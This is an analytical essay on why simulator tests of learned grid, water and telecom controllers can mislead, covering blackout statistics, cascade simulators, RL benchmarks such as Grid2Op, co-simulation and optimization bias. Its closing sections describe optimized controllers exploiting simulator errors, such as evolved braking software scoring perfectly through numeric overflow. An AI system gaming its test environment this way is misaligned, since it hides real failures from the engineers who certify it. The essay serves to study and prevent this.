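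A model built on the network equations is a better guide to unfamiliar conditions than a curve fitted to past data, because physical laws still hold in those conditions. For example, power balances at every bus at 120 percent of nominal voltage just as it does at 100 percent. The model is less reliable for the equipment and control software attached to the network, because their behaviour changes under stress.

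### Five comparisons in a decade

If a class of stressed states accounts for 0.1 percent of hours, about nine hours a year, but half of the expected loss from outages, then an hour in that class causes, on average, about a thousand times as much loss as an ordinary hour. If engineers compare the model with one recorded event every 24 months, as the North American rule generally requires, they make five comparisons in a decade.

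If those events fell at random hours, the chance that at least one came from the stressed class would be 1 − 0.999⁵, or about half a percent. Disturbances are not spread evenly, because storms and heavy demand cause many of them. But even if a stressed hour is 100 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce one of these events, the chance is only about 38 percent. After ten years of validation, probably nobody has checked the model in the states that cause half the loss.

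A model's error in extreme conditions can reverse the conclusion about whether a controller reduces losses. For example, if ordinary and stressed hours each account for half of existing losses, a controller might cut losses by 10 percent in ordinary hours but raise them by 30 percent in stressed hours. If the model fails to reproduce the increase, the test shows total losses falling by 5 percent. In service, they rise by 10 percent (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.10).

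### How large blackouts get

These numbers are invented, but the historical record suggests that extreme events may account for more than half the loss. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analyses blackout reports from 1984 to 2006. The western grid had 111 blackouts of at least 100 MW, about five a year, and roughly a quarter of them exceeded 1,000 MW. The paper defines risk as probability times cost, and assumes that cost grows as the 1.5th power of the megawatts lost because larger blackouts also tend to last longer. On that assumption, blackouts above 1,000 MW carried more than ten times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost is instead proportional to the megawatts lost, the ratio falls to between two and three.

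The reason is the heavy tail of the size distribution. Over a wide range, the probability that a blackout exceeds size s follows a power law,

P(S > s) ≈ (s / s₀)^−α,

where s₀ is the size at which the tail begins. For the western grid, α is about 1, which means that a blackout ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. If probability fell exponentially with size instead, the largest blackouts would be so improbable that planners could ignore them. The actual records include one of 30,390 MW, and blackouts above 10,000 MW occurred about once every 11 years on average.

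A heavy tail also makes averages unreliable. Carreras and colleagues put the mean size of a western blackout at roughly 1,500 MW and the standard deviation at 4,500 MW. With five blackouts a year, an estimate of the mean would still have a standard error of about 280 MW after 50 years of records, and the grid would have changed greatly over that time.

Local networks show the same pattern. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outage costs at five US utilities with 6 to 17 years of data each. Four had α between 0.73 and 1.00, and the fifth, which is mainly urban, had 1.47. An unbounded power law with α of 1 or less has an infinite mean, so they capped the cost at that of a month-long total blackout. Even with the cap, they concluded that estimating the mean cost of large events would take impractical amounts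 of data. They recommend averaging the logarithm of the cost instead, which gives a stable measure of the trend. For the first four utilities, estimating the ordinary mean as precisely would take at least a hundred times as many events.

Nobody knows what the distribution of blackout sizes looks like at its upper end. No blackout has yet covered a whole North American interconnection, and the probability may drop off before blackouts reach that size. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), a study of local outages, considers it unlikely that the largest possible blackout is already in the data. It therefore extends the observed trend beyond the largest recorded event, but calls the extension somewhat uncertain.

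### Behaviour that appears only under stress

On the morning of 28 April 2025, grid operators' calculations showed that the Spanish system was "N-1 secure", meaning that it could lose any single line or generator and keep working. Generators began to trip at 12:32, and within about 90 seconds Spain and Portugal had lost all their load. The trade publication Digital Substation gives this sequence in its summary of the final report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, adds technical detail. Iberdrola and Endesa, which have power plants on that grid, paid for the review, so its criticisms of how the grid was run call for some caution.

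Protection thresholds drove the collapse. Many Spanish solar and wind plants reach the 400 kV grid through shared substations with a 220 kV section. According to EPRI, the voltage on the 400 kV side was probably still within limits when the first of these plants disconnected, but it was rising fast, in some places by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. The transformers may have been unable to change taps quickly enough, so the voltage on the 220 kV side rose too high and protection disconnected the plants. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and tripped more of them. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips violated requirements. In a model that assumed compliant relay settings, those plants would have stayed connected.

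Equipment also behaves differently outside its usual range. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and the current at which it touches a tree depends on the wind, the temperature and how recently the trees were trimmed. Water models have a similar weakness. A standard EPANET run assumes customers receive their full demand at any pressure. After a main bursts, it can therefore compute impossible negative pressures, unless the engineer selects the option that reduces demand as pressure falls.

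Some of these responses stay hidden for years. In the North American blackout of 2003, four generators in New York City tripped and investigators found no reason. In a 2007 disturbance, the same four tripped or rapidly cut their output when the frequency dipped to 59.863 Hz, and engineers traced the cause to frequency-sensitive turbine controls, according to the IEEE Power & Energy Society's *System Disturbance and Blackout Analysis* (2023). Any model built between the two events would have lacked this mechanism, even if its developers had worked carefully from the known facts.

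Customers' equipment may disconnect itself, as data centers have done, and grid operators may disconnect customers deliberately. Automatic load shedding is meant to stabilize a grid that is short of generation, but EPRI notes that in Spain it may have worsened the overvoltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltages. Modellers have to choose how load responds to such conditions, and *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) found that this choice significantly affects the simulated risk of a cascade.

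Measurements are least adequate during extreme events, when engineers most need them to validate models. Many of the devices that tripped early in the Iberian event had no high-resolution recorder, and investigators relying on slower control-room data can misjudge what happened within a second. Even a real extreme event may therefore add little to the validation domain. A controller using the same slow data would also have been acting on outdated information about the grid.

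Human operators are harder still to simulate. Control room staff in Spain made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Some of these actions reconnected lines to calm power oscillations, but this tended to raise the voltage. Analysis programs in control rooms typically run every five or ten minutes, so they can fall behind rapid switching, as would a digital twin that updates at the same rate. A simulator of such a morning also needs a rule for what the operators will do next. IEEE PES (2018), describing an expert panel on cascading failures, warned that neither the components nor the operators are likely to "perform exactly as the modeling tools predict" in an emergency.

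### Simulators of cascading failure

Researchers have built simulators specifically for cascades, in which one outage overloads other equipment and causes further outages. OPA, named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska, is among the best studied. Each simulated day, OPA randomly removes lines with a small probability p₀. It then recalculates the power flows and adjusts generation to avoid cutting off customers. Any line that reaches its limit fails with probability p₁, and the program repeats the calculation until no more lines fail. Simulated demand grows by about 2 percent a year, and engineers in the simulation strengthen the lines involved in each blackout.

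Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019), in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, compared OPA's output with historical data from the western grid. On models with 1,553 and 2,504 buses, the distributions of blackout size and of lines lost per blackout matched the records well. With a detailed model of 19,402 buses, they write, the comparison "fails fairly badly". They traced the problem to the tree-like lines at the edges of the larger network, which made up 56 percent of its lines, compared with 11 percent in the smallest model. After they divided p₁ by ten for those lines, the match was very good.

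The modellers had a physical argument for treating such lines differently, but they chose the tenfold cut because it made the output fit the same records they then used to judge the fit. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) had earlier improved OPA's match by adding parameters for weather. Neither result is a prediction of data the modellers had not yet seen.

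OPA also uses a simplified power flow calculation (DC load flow) that leaves out reactive power and holds voltages fixed, so it cannot produce an overvoltage collapse like the Iberian one under any settings. It still matches blackout sizes, which shows that a simulator can get the long-run statistics right without containing the mechanism of a particular blackout. Those statistics are enough for a planner who wants to know how often large blackouts occur, but a certifier testing a voltage controller needs a simulator that includes the mechanism.

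*Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2016), an IEEE working group's review of the field, states that reproducing one historical cascade does not make a simulator valid for all operating conditions. Two properly validated tools can produce different sequences from the same disturbance, because a tiny difference in a computed current determines whether a line trips. The paper recommends comparing statistics instead. A simulator that fails to reproduce the heavy tail is not valid for long cascades, but one that reproduces it may still be wrong. The paper also describes a test on the Italian grid in which a simplified simulator agreed well with a detailed dynamic one early in the cascades, when overloads were the main cause of outages, but poorly in the later stages.

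Members of the group later ran several widely used tools on a single test network. Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, found common trends but also discrepancies, and concluded that an engineer's choice of tool can affect the recommendations. Cotilla-Sanchez (2024), in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, extended the comparison to a dynamic simulator called COSMIC, simulating all 7,140 possible pairs of line outages on the same 120-line network and an equal number of random triples. COSMIC followed the historical trend fairly well for small and medium blackouts but produced more very large ones than most of the other tools. He says the reasons need further study.

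Tools can also agree on the size of a blackout and disagree about which lines fail. Cotilla-Sanchez measures this with a score that averages, over all starting disturbances,

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of later outages in the two simulators. If one tool loses lines 3, 7 and 9 and the other loses 3, 7 and 12, the score is 2/4, although both lost three lines. The difference matters to a controller that has learned to protect line 9.

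More encouragingly, Fitzmaurice (2012) found substantial agreement between a dynamic simulator and one that computes a sequence of steady states, though how closely they agreed depended largely on how each represented line failures. This suggests that some conclusions hold under either method, although both simulators could still be wrong.

### Generating extremes in the simulator

Developers may reply that they can simulate as many extreme events as they like, but random sampling is a slow way to do so. If a dangerous combination of outages occurs in one hour out of a million, a billion simulated hours contain about a thousand examples.

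Importance sampling reduces the work by drawing rare conditions more often and correcting for it afterwards. The estimated probability of a breach is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ Iᵢ · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ),

where Iᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a breach and 0 otherwise, f is the probability of the condition in service, and g is its probability in the test. If the tester draws the dangerous combination in one run out of ten, each such run gets a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵. Ten thousand runs then supply the same thousand examples as a billion ordinary ones. Researchers have adapted related methods to cascades. In "splitting", for example, the program copies the runs that come closest to failure and continues from the copies, while *Risk Assessment of Multi-timescale Cascading Outages based on Markovian Tree Search* (2016) arranges possible cascades as a tree and searches its branches.

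Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, searches for the most likely way a controller could fail. A second program, often trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances step by step. It might trip a line, wait until the controller has moved several taps, and then freeze a voltage sensor. It earns a reward for causing a breach and loses points for improbable disturbances, so it learns to find plausible failures. An engineer gets a specific sequence of events to examine, which is often more useful than a probability.

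Such searches can uncover real weaknesses. Bialek and colleagues describe a project in which a program tested about 31,000 combinations of outages on a 50,000-bus model of the eastern US grid. It found possible cascade triggers that the participating utilities had not known about.

But all of these methods search the model, so neither better sampling nor more runs changes the model's own error. That error may be larger than usual in these tests, because the search leads to conditions far outside the validation domain. The weights are another source of error because they depend on f, the real frequency of rare conditions, which has to be estimated. If an engineer's estimate of f for the dangerous combination is ten times too low, that combination's contribution to p̂ is also ten times too low.

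A tester can have the search vary the model as well as the disturbances, for instance by setting each relay threshold anywhere from 105 to 120 percent of nominal voltage. This would expose a controller that is safe only if every plant's settings match its data sheet, and identify the plants whose settings most need checking on site. The search would not have found the frequency-sensitive turbine controls in New York before 2007, because no model contained a parameter for them.

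## Test environments that leave out other sectors

A search through a simulator can vary only what the simulator contains, and developers usually train and compare learned controllers in simulators that contain one sector each. Researchers call a simulator an environment when it has fixed rules for what the controller observes, which actions it may take, how it is scored and when a run ends. In most grid environments, communications always work, and in most water environments, pumps always have electricity. On real networks these services can fail, often in the same emergencies that are hardest for a controller to handle.

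### Grid2Op and its contests

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that RTE, the French transmission grid operator, developed Grid2Op for training controllers away from the physical network. Grid2Op is also the basis of a series of contests called "Learning to Run a Power Network", in which teams submit controllers that must keep a simulated grid running.

Each step in Grid2Op usually represents five minutes. The software reads from a data file how much each customer will consume and each generator will produce. It then applies the controller's action, which might switch a line, regroup the connections inside a substation or change a generator's output. A separate solver computes the power flows. If a line has carried too much current for too long, Grid2Op disconnects it and runs the solver again. It can also take lines out for maintenance, or let an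 "opponent" program disconnect them without warning. According to its documentation, Grid2Op focuses on decisions that a person could make today, does not aim to simulate faster automatic controls, and has not been tested in production.

*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) describes contest scores that range from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100 for completing the scenario while keeping costs low. A controller that does nothing scores 0, and one that only completes the scenario scores 80. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that teams from Baidu and Huawei took the top two places on both tracks of a 2020 contest despite lacking experience in the power sector. This was possible because everything that affects the score is inside the simulator.

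Grid2Op's tasks are still hard. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), developed with help from grid operators, turned its networks into a standard benchmark in which each run lasts a simulated month. On the smallest network, with 14 substations, the best standard algorithm kept the grid running for 99 percent of the month, helped by a rule that made it do nothing while lines had spare capacity. On the networks with 36 and 118 substations, no algorithm in the main comparison got beyond 29 percent. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, found that a plain reinforcement learning controller typically failed within 50 steps of a forced line outage. Grid2Op can therefore expose weak controllers, as long as the trouble starts on the grid.

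The standard "complete observation" in Grid2Op includes everything on the grid, without noise, but nothing from other sectors. According to Grid2Op's mathematical description, most of its environments by default hide only the future and the solver's internal parameters from the controller, and the production and consumption data are balanced in advance, typically by a separate program. Because the model has no variable for the pressure in a gas plant's pipeline, the plant can raise its output whenever its capacity and ramp rate allow. Marchesini and colleagues list improvements that would make the benchmark more realistic, including larger networks, real data and an exhaustive check of single failures, but they do not list fuel supply or communications.

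Human operators appear only in the scoring. In one environment, the controller can raise an alert for a line, which means that it expects to fail within an hour if the opponent disconnects that line. If the disconnection then happens, the controller earns −1 for an alert followed by survival, +1 for survival without an alert, +2 for an alert followed by failure, and −10 for a failure without one. With a probability p of failure, an alert pays when

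2p − (1 − p) > −10p + (1 − p),

which means when p is above 1/7. This gives the controller a reason to report its own doubts, but no simulated operator receives the alert or acts on it.

Two design choices also keep emergencies out of the data. The organizers of the first contest wanted every scenario to have a solution, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), so the contest leaves out situations that no action can resolve. A run also ends as soon as any customer loses supply. Other sectors begin to fail only after that point, when phone masts and gas compressors have lost power and the control room has to keep the rest of the grid running.

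### Water and communication environments

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) offers six environments meant to resemble real tasks. The water environment runs on EPANET. The controller observes tank levels, pressures at selected junctions, estimated total demand and the time of day, then chooses which pumps to run. Its reward increases with the share of demand it meets and decreases with the risk of tanks overflowing. In 20 test runs, a learned controller did better than the network's default rules.

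The reward does not account for the price of electricity, and the simulated pumps never lose power. Salaorni and colleagues list partial observability, where a controller sees only part of the system's state, as a real-world challenge, but they attribute it to only one of their six environments, a simulation of currency trading. They warn that a strong score does not guarantee equivalent performance in the real world.

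*WaterAdmin* (2026), which tests AI agents on a standard EPANET network of 97 nodes, allows pumps to run at up to three times their base speed. A pump's power demand rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so at three times its base speed it could draw about 27 times its normal power. A real pumping station's grid connection would not allow this, but the simulated network has no such connection.

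Some water tools do include failures of this kind. Artelt, Kyriakou and colleagues (2024) describe one in *A Toolbox for Supporting Research on AI in Water Distribution Networks*. It has an environment for training controllers and includes five types of sensor fault and two types of communication failure. They note that another program, WNTR, can simulate power outages. The developer still has to decide when each failure happens, because the tools do not include the grid that would cause it.

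For communication networks, the ns3-gym package connects the packet simulator ns-3 to reinforcement learning software. A simulated router keeps working unless the test's designer switches it off. ns-3 has battery models, mainly for wireless devices, but it doesn't simulate the power grid that recharges them.

| Environment | What it computes | What it normally assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid2Op | Power flows, overloads, line outages, maintenance | Instant and exact measurements, commands that arrive, fuel for every plant |
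| Gym4ReaL's water network | Flows, pressures, tank levels, unmet demand | Electricity for pumps, working sensors, staff to repair faults |
| ns-3 with ns3-gym | Queues, delay, packet loss | Electricity at every router and mast, staff to repair faults |

### Gas and electricity in Texas, 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas raised demand for heating and froze gas wells and parts of power plants. Early on 15 February, generators failed so quickly that the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. Nine minutes at that level would have triggered protection on many of the remaining generators. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, ordered utilities to disconnect customers, and the cuts reached about 20,000 MW.

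Some of the circuits that the utilities cut supplied gas wells, processing plants and compressors. Many owners had never registered these sites as critical, so the utilities did not know to spare them. Some owners had joined a programme that paid them to disconnect in an emergency. Without electricity, these sites delivered less gas, so pipeline pressure fell and gas-fired plants lost fuel. This worsened the power shortage that had caused the cuts.

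Suppose each megawatt of cuts takes away the fuel for φ megawatts of generation. An initial shortage S then leads to total cuts of

S + φS + φ²S + … = S/(1 − φ).

With φ = 0.2, a shortage of 10,000 MW grows to 12,500 MW. A grid-only simulator sets φ to zero. A controller that decides which circuits to cut could then choose the one that supplies the gas compressor, perhaps because that circuit serves few households.

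The feedback made the crisis worse but did not start it. Gas output had already fallen before the cuts began, and the joint FERC-NERC inquiry found that frozen equipment at the power plants caused more generator outages than fuel problems did. Nobody can read φ directly from the records, because the same wells were losing power and freezing at once.

### Electricity and telecoms in Italy, 2003

At about three in the morning on 28 September 2003, a heavily loaded line in Switzerland sagged into a tree and tripped. A second Swiss line took on more load, and about 24 minutes later it also sagged into a tree and tripped. Italy's remaining links to its neighbours tripped within seconds, and the country lost about a quarter of its supply. Automatic load shedding could not make up the difference. Generators tripped as the frequency fell, and about two and a half minutes after the links tripped,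 all of mainland Italy had lost power.

A 2010 paper in *Nature* by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues made a more elaborate version of the story famous. In their account, failing power stations shut down communication nodes, which caused more power stations to fail. Their mathematical model has two random networks in which every node needs a partner in the other network. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses contact with the largest connected part of its own network. If each node has k links on average, a single random network collapses when the fraction of surviving nodes drops below 1/k, while the coupled pair collapses below about 2.46/k. With k = 4, the single network can lose 75 percent of its nodes before it collapses and the coupled pair only about 39 percent.

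The mathematics is sound, but Italy is a doubtful example of it. UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, investigated the collapse and attributed it to line overloads, slow countermeasures and generators that tripped too early. No step in its explanation depends on a telecom failure. The timing is also evidence against the popular account, because the collapse took minutes and important telecom sites usually have batteries that last for hours. Telecom failures are more plausible as an obstacle to restoring power, after batteries have run down.

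Coupling can also reduce risk. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) replaced the abstract networks with models closer to how power grids fail. In all but their most extreme case, more coupling between power and communications reduced vulnerability, because the control system could use its data to stop a cascade. Whether coupling raises or lowers vulnerability, and by how much, can depend on the model.

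### A voltage controller that loses its measurements

A small invented example shows how a controller can depend on a telecom service that its test takes for granted. Once a minute, a learned controller sends new reactive-power settings to the inverters on a power line. Let vₖ be the percentage by which the voltage exceeds its target in minute k. Training has produced a rule that amounts to correcting a fraction g = 0.8 of the latest reading. When readings arrive at once,

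vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − g·vₖ = (1 − g)vₖ.

If a burst of sunshine raises the voltage by 4 percent, the error falls to 0.8 percent after one minute and 0.16 percent after two. The controller passes every grid-only test with limits of ±5 percent.

Then a fault on a neighbouring line cuts the power to the phone mast that relays the readings. The mast's battery runs out after a few hours. The readings now travel through a congested mast farther away and arrive two minutes late:

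vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − g·vₖ₋₂.

After the same burst of sunshine, the minute-by-minute errors are 4, 4, 4, 0.8, −2.4, −5.6, −6.2, −4.3, 0.2, 5.2 and 8.6 percent. The controller keeps correcting an error it has already removed, and the swings grow until the inverters reach their limits.

With a delay of m minutes, the rule is stable only if

g < 2 sin(π / (4m + 2)).

The limit on g is 2 without a delay, 1 with a one-minute delay and about 0.62 with a two-minute delay. Training in a simulator without delays rewards fast correction, so it favours values of g near 1. A slower controller with g = 0.3 would have kept the voltage stable in both cases.

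If the readings stop altogether, the result depends on what the control system substitutes for them. If it keeps repeating the last reading of +4 percent, the controller lowers the voltage by 3.2 percentage points a minute and breaches the lower limit in three minutes. A missing reading may also appear as zero, which is how *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) models a sensor that loses power. A voltage controller would interpret the zero as a total voltage collapse and raise the voltage as high as the inverters allow.

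An engineer can prevent all of this by time-stamping the readings and freezing the settings when the readings are too old. But a test with perfect communications won't show that this is necessary, so someone has to think of it on their own.

Adding random delays to the test would help, but drawing them independently of grid stress can badly understate the risk. Suppose the grid is under stress in 0.1 percent of hours and the telecom network has serious delays in 0.1 percent. If the tester draws the two independently, they coincide in one hour out of a million, or about once in 114 years. If power outages cause delays, so that 30 percent of stressed hours also have them, the two coincide 300 times as often, for more than two and a half hours a year.

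### Connecting the simulators

Co-simulation runs separate simulators side by side and exchanges values between them during the run. HELICS, open-source software from US national laboratories, is a widely used tool for this. It lets each simulator advance to its next point in time once no other simulator can still send data for an earlier moment.

In the voltage example, a grid simulator would compute the voltages and report which masts have power. A telecom simulator would drain the batteries of the masts without power, reroute the traffic and deliver each reading to the controller after the resulting delay. The controller would send its settings back through the telecom simulator too. The outage would then cause the delay, as on a real network, so the tester would not have to guess how often outages and delays coincide. Each sector can also keep the simulator that its engineers know and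 have validated.

Exchanging values between simulators can introduce errors. If they do so once a minute, each may use values from the others that are up to a minute old. In the example, a spurious delay of one minute would halve the highest stable value of g. Engineers can shorten the interval or repeat each step until the values agree, but both take more computing time. Checking for these errors is part of verification and requires no field data.

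Validation is harder because the links between simulators can be wrong even if each simulator matches recordings from its own sector. Four sectors have up to twelve directed links, such as the effect of electricity on water and of water on electricity. Modelling the effect of electricity on telecoms alone requires knowing which circuit feeds each mast, how old its battery is and whether a technician can bring a generator in time. This information belongs to different companies, and much of it is confidential or out of date. Outages that affect several sectors are also rarer than ordinary grid disturbances, and each company's logs cover only its own equipment. Reviews have found few interdependency models that anyone had checked against a real outage.

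A co-simulation with uncertain links can still reveal weaknesses. If a controller fails under plausible assumptions about batteries and delays, its developers have something specific to fix or to check on site. A pass is only as reliable as the assumed links, most of which have not been validated against real events.

### Other controllers on the same grid

Most tests also include just one learned controller. Suppose three vendors each install the voltage controller from the example on the same line, and each one reacts to the same reading. With no delay at all, the combined correction is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times the error, so

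vₖ₊₁ = (1 − 2.4)vₖ = −1.4vₖ.

An error of 4 percent becomes −5.6 percent a minute later and 7.8 percent a minute after that, even though each controller would have passed its own test.

In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the US research organization RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) adapted an earlier game-theory model to study a grid with many AI users. The model's "operators" are companies that generate power or buy it for groups of customers, not control room staff. They take turns choosing how much to produce or consume, and everyone loses when production and consumption differ.

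An operator picks action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp[T·u(a)] / Σ exp[T·u(a′)],

where u is the action's payoff, the sum covers all available actions, and a higher T makes the best action more likely. Operators with AI could choose from every possible action, while those without could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns at each of several levels of adoption. With a few AI users of each type, the total payoff moved toward its best value and mostly stayed there. With more of them, a growing number of runs slid toward a much worse but stable outcome. In the paper's words, the system performs well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold".

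The working paper attributes the slide to operators with the full menu, who occasionally picked a bad action that could be far larger than anyone else could offset in one turn. Operators with a short menu could make only small mistakes, so they acted as a buffer. When the researchers restricted AI users to nearby actions as well, the slide disappeared. The other AI advantages they tried, such as faster decisions and more reliable communications, did not produce it. RAND's popular summary suggests a more complicated explanation, that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

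This result also comes from a simulation, and it is preliminary. The paper has not been through formal peer review, and the team could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model. The same slide also occurred in their version of the original game, where every operator has the full list of options and none has AI. The model represents AI as a longer list of options combined with a fixed tendency to choose badly now and then, and a real learned controller may not have that tendency. The simulation gives certifiers a reason to test controllers in groups and to limit how far each can move in one step, but they can't use it to determine how many AI operators a real grid could accommodate.

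## How optimized controllers exploit simulator errors

Engineers derive most fixed rules from physics and experience, so a simulator's errors raise or lower a rule's test score largely by chance. Training a learned controller, however, involves searching for actions that score well in the simulator. Some of these actions score well because they would work on the real system and others because the simulator computes their consequences wrongly, and training rewards both equally.

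Suppose an operator allows voltages of up to 110 percent of nominal on part of its grid. A relay at a large solar plant there disconnects the plant at 108 percent, but the simulator has the threshold at 112 percent. A fixed rule that holds the voltage near 102 percent rarely comes close to either threshold, so the error hardly affects its test. A controller trained to reduce losses will tend to raise the voltage, because the same power then needs less current. Line losses fall with the square of the voltage, so running at 109 percent instead of 102 saves about 12 percent of them. This has no drawback in the simulator, but on the real grid it causes the plant to disconnect.

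Both tests use the same model with the same error, but training has steered one controller into the range where the error matters. Training can therefore increase the probability of a real breach that does not appear in the simulator. More simulated runs do not reduce this part of the risk.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection inflates scores even if the simulator's errors are random and favour no particular kind of action. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a person estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero.

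The disappointment grows with the number of options. For N equally good policies (a policy is a controller's rule for choosing actions) whose scores carry independent, normally distributed errors eᵢ with standard deviation σ, it is

E[max(e₁, …, e_N)] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

Suppose 10,000 policies would each keep voltages within limits in 95 percent of hours, and each simulated score has an error of one percentage point. The highest-scoring policy would score about 98.9 percent, or 3.9 points above its true performance. The overestimate would be about 2.5 points with 100 policies and 4.9 with a million.

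Real differences in quality reduce the effect. If the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. Smith and Winkler first published 0.22 for the first case, but replaced it in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) because their simulation contained an error.

Similar policies also tend to have similar errors. If the errors of any two policies have a correlation of 0.75, the 3.9 points shrink by half. But the error that all the policies share still biases every score, and comparing the policies cannot reveal it.

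Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward the value one would have expected beforehand. If the true scores of the policies vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, the corrected score is

m + (score − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

For the 10,000 equally good policies, τ is zero and every corrected score is 95 percent. To use the formula, a certifier needs σ, the typical size of the simulator's errors, and can only get it by comparing the simulator with the real system.

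### How errors grow with the planning horizon

A controller acts many times, and each action starts from the state that the previous one produced. A simulator that is slightly wrong at each step can therefore be badly wrong about the total score. Kearns and Singh put a limit on this error in 2002, in a result called the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

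|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

V is a policy's expected total reward on the real system, and V̂ is the same quantity in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the reward for one step, and ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, and it is 100 for γ = 0.99. The gap between V and V̂ due to reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, while the gap due to errors in the system's behaviour grows with the square of the horizon, because one wrong step also makes the states at all later steps wrong.

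The standard proof overstates the damage at long horizons, since it lets the model misplace more than 100 percent of the probability. Lobel and Parr keep track of the overlap between the real and simulated states and obtain the tightest possible limit:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

If the rewards are exact and the model misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.01), the worst possible error is 4 percent of the maximum score over a horizon of 10 steps, 33 percent over 100 steps and 83 percent over 1,000. Grid2Op uses five-minute steps, so 100 steps cover about eight hours.

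Lobel and Parr show that the limit is tight with a system of two states. One state gives a reward at every step and the other gives none, and only one of the two versions of the system has a small chance of moving from the first state to the second. A grid would fit this description if it had a small chance of a permanent blackout and its model had none. Real grids recover from blackouts, and feedback cancels many small errors before they build up, so typical errors should be far below the limit.

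When developers optimize a policy in the model, its real performance can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the error limit. The model may overestimate the chosen policy's performance by as much as the limit and underestimate the best policy's by the same amount.

Nobody can calculate the limit for a real grid, because ε_T has to cover every state and action, and recordings cover only the states that existing controllers have produced. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error over recorded data instead, but adds a term for the difference between the new policy and the one running when the data were collected. The guarantee is therefore weakest for controllers that differ most from current practice, and an operator may be buying a new controller for that difference.

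### Experiments with robots and games

Robotics researchers ran into these problems early because they could move a controller from the simulator to a real machine in minutes. Many used artificial evolution, in which a program copies the best-scoring controllers with small random changes over many generations.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, from measurements of its sensors and motors. In the simulator, they evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or drive toward a lamp, with no noise, the amount measured on the robot, or twice that amount. They ran the evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, 30 runs in all. They then tested the resulting controllers on the real robot and rated from 0 to 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

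| Noise in the simulator | Average match, obstacle avoidance | Average match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In simulation without noise, one controller learned to circle the arena forever by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it could not settle into this circuit, and it hit objects on the side where its controller could not detect them. In simulation with double noise, one light seeker came to depend on the noise. When the robot faced the lamp, both of its light sensors read slightly below the threshold for driving forward, and only the exaggerated noise pushed the readings above it. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

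The researchers assigned the ratings subjectively, there were only five runs, and the researchers say the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than many other robots. Still, the light seeker is a warning for developers who add extra randomness to a simulator hoping to cover its errors.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Some involve badly chosen scores, and others involve simulator errors. In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the force value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as perfectly gentle braking.

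Correcting one simulator error may only expose another. In another of the anecdotes, physicists used an evolutionary program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. They patched their energy model and tried again, but the new results violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues selected these stories because they were surprising, so the collection is no guide to how often such exploits occur.

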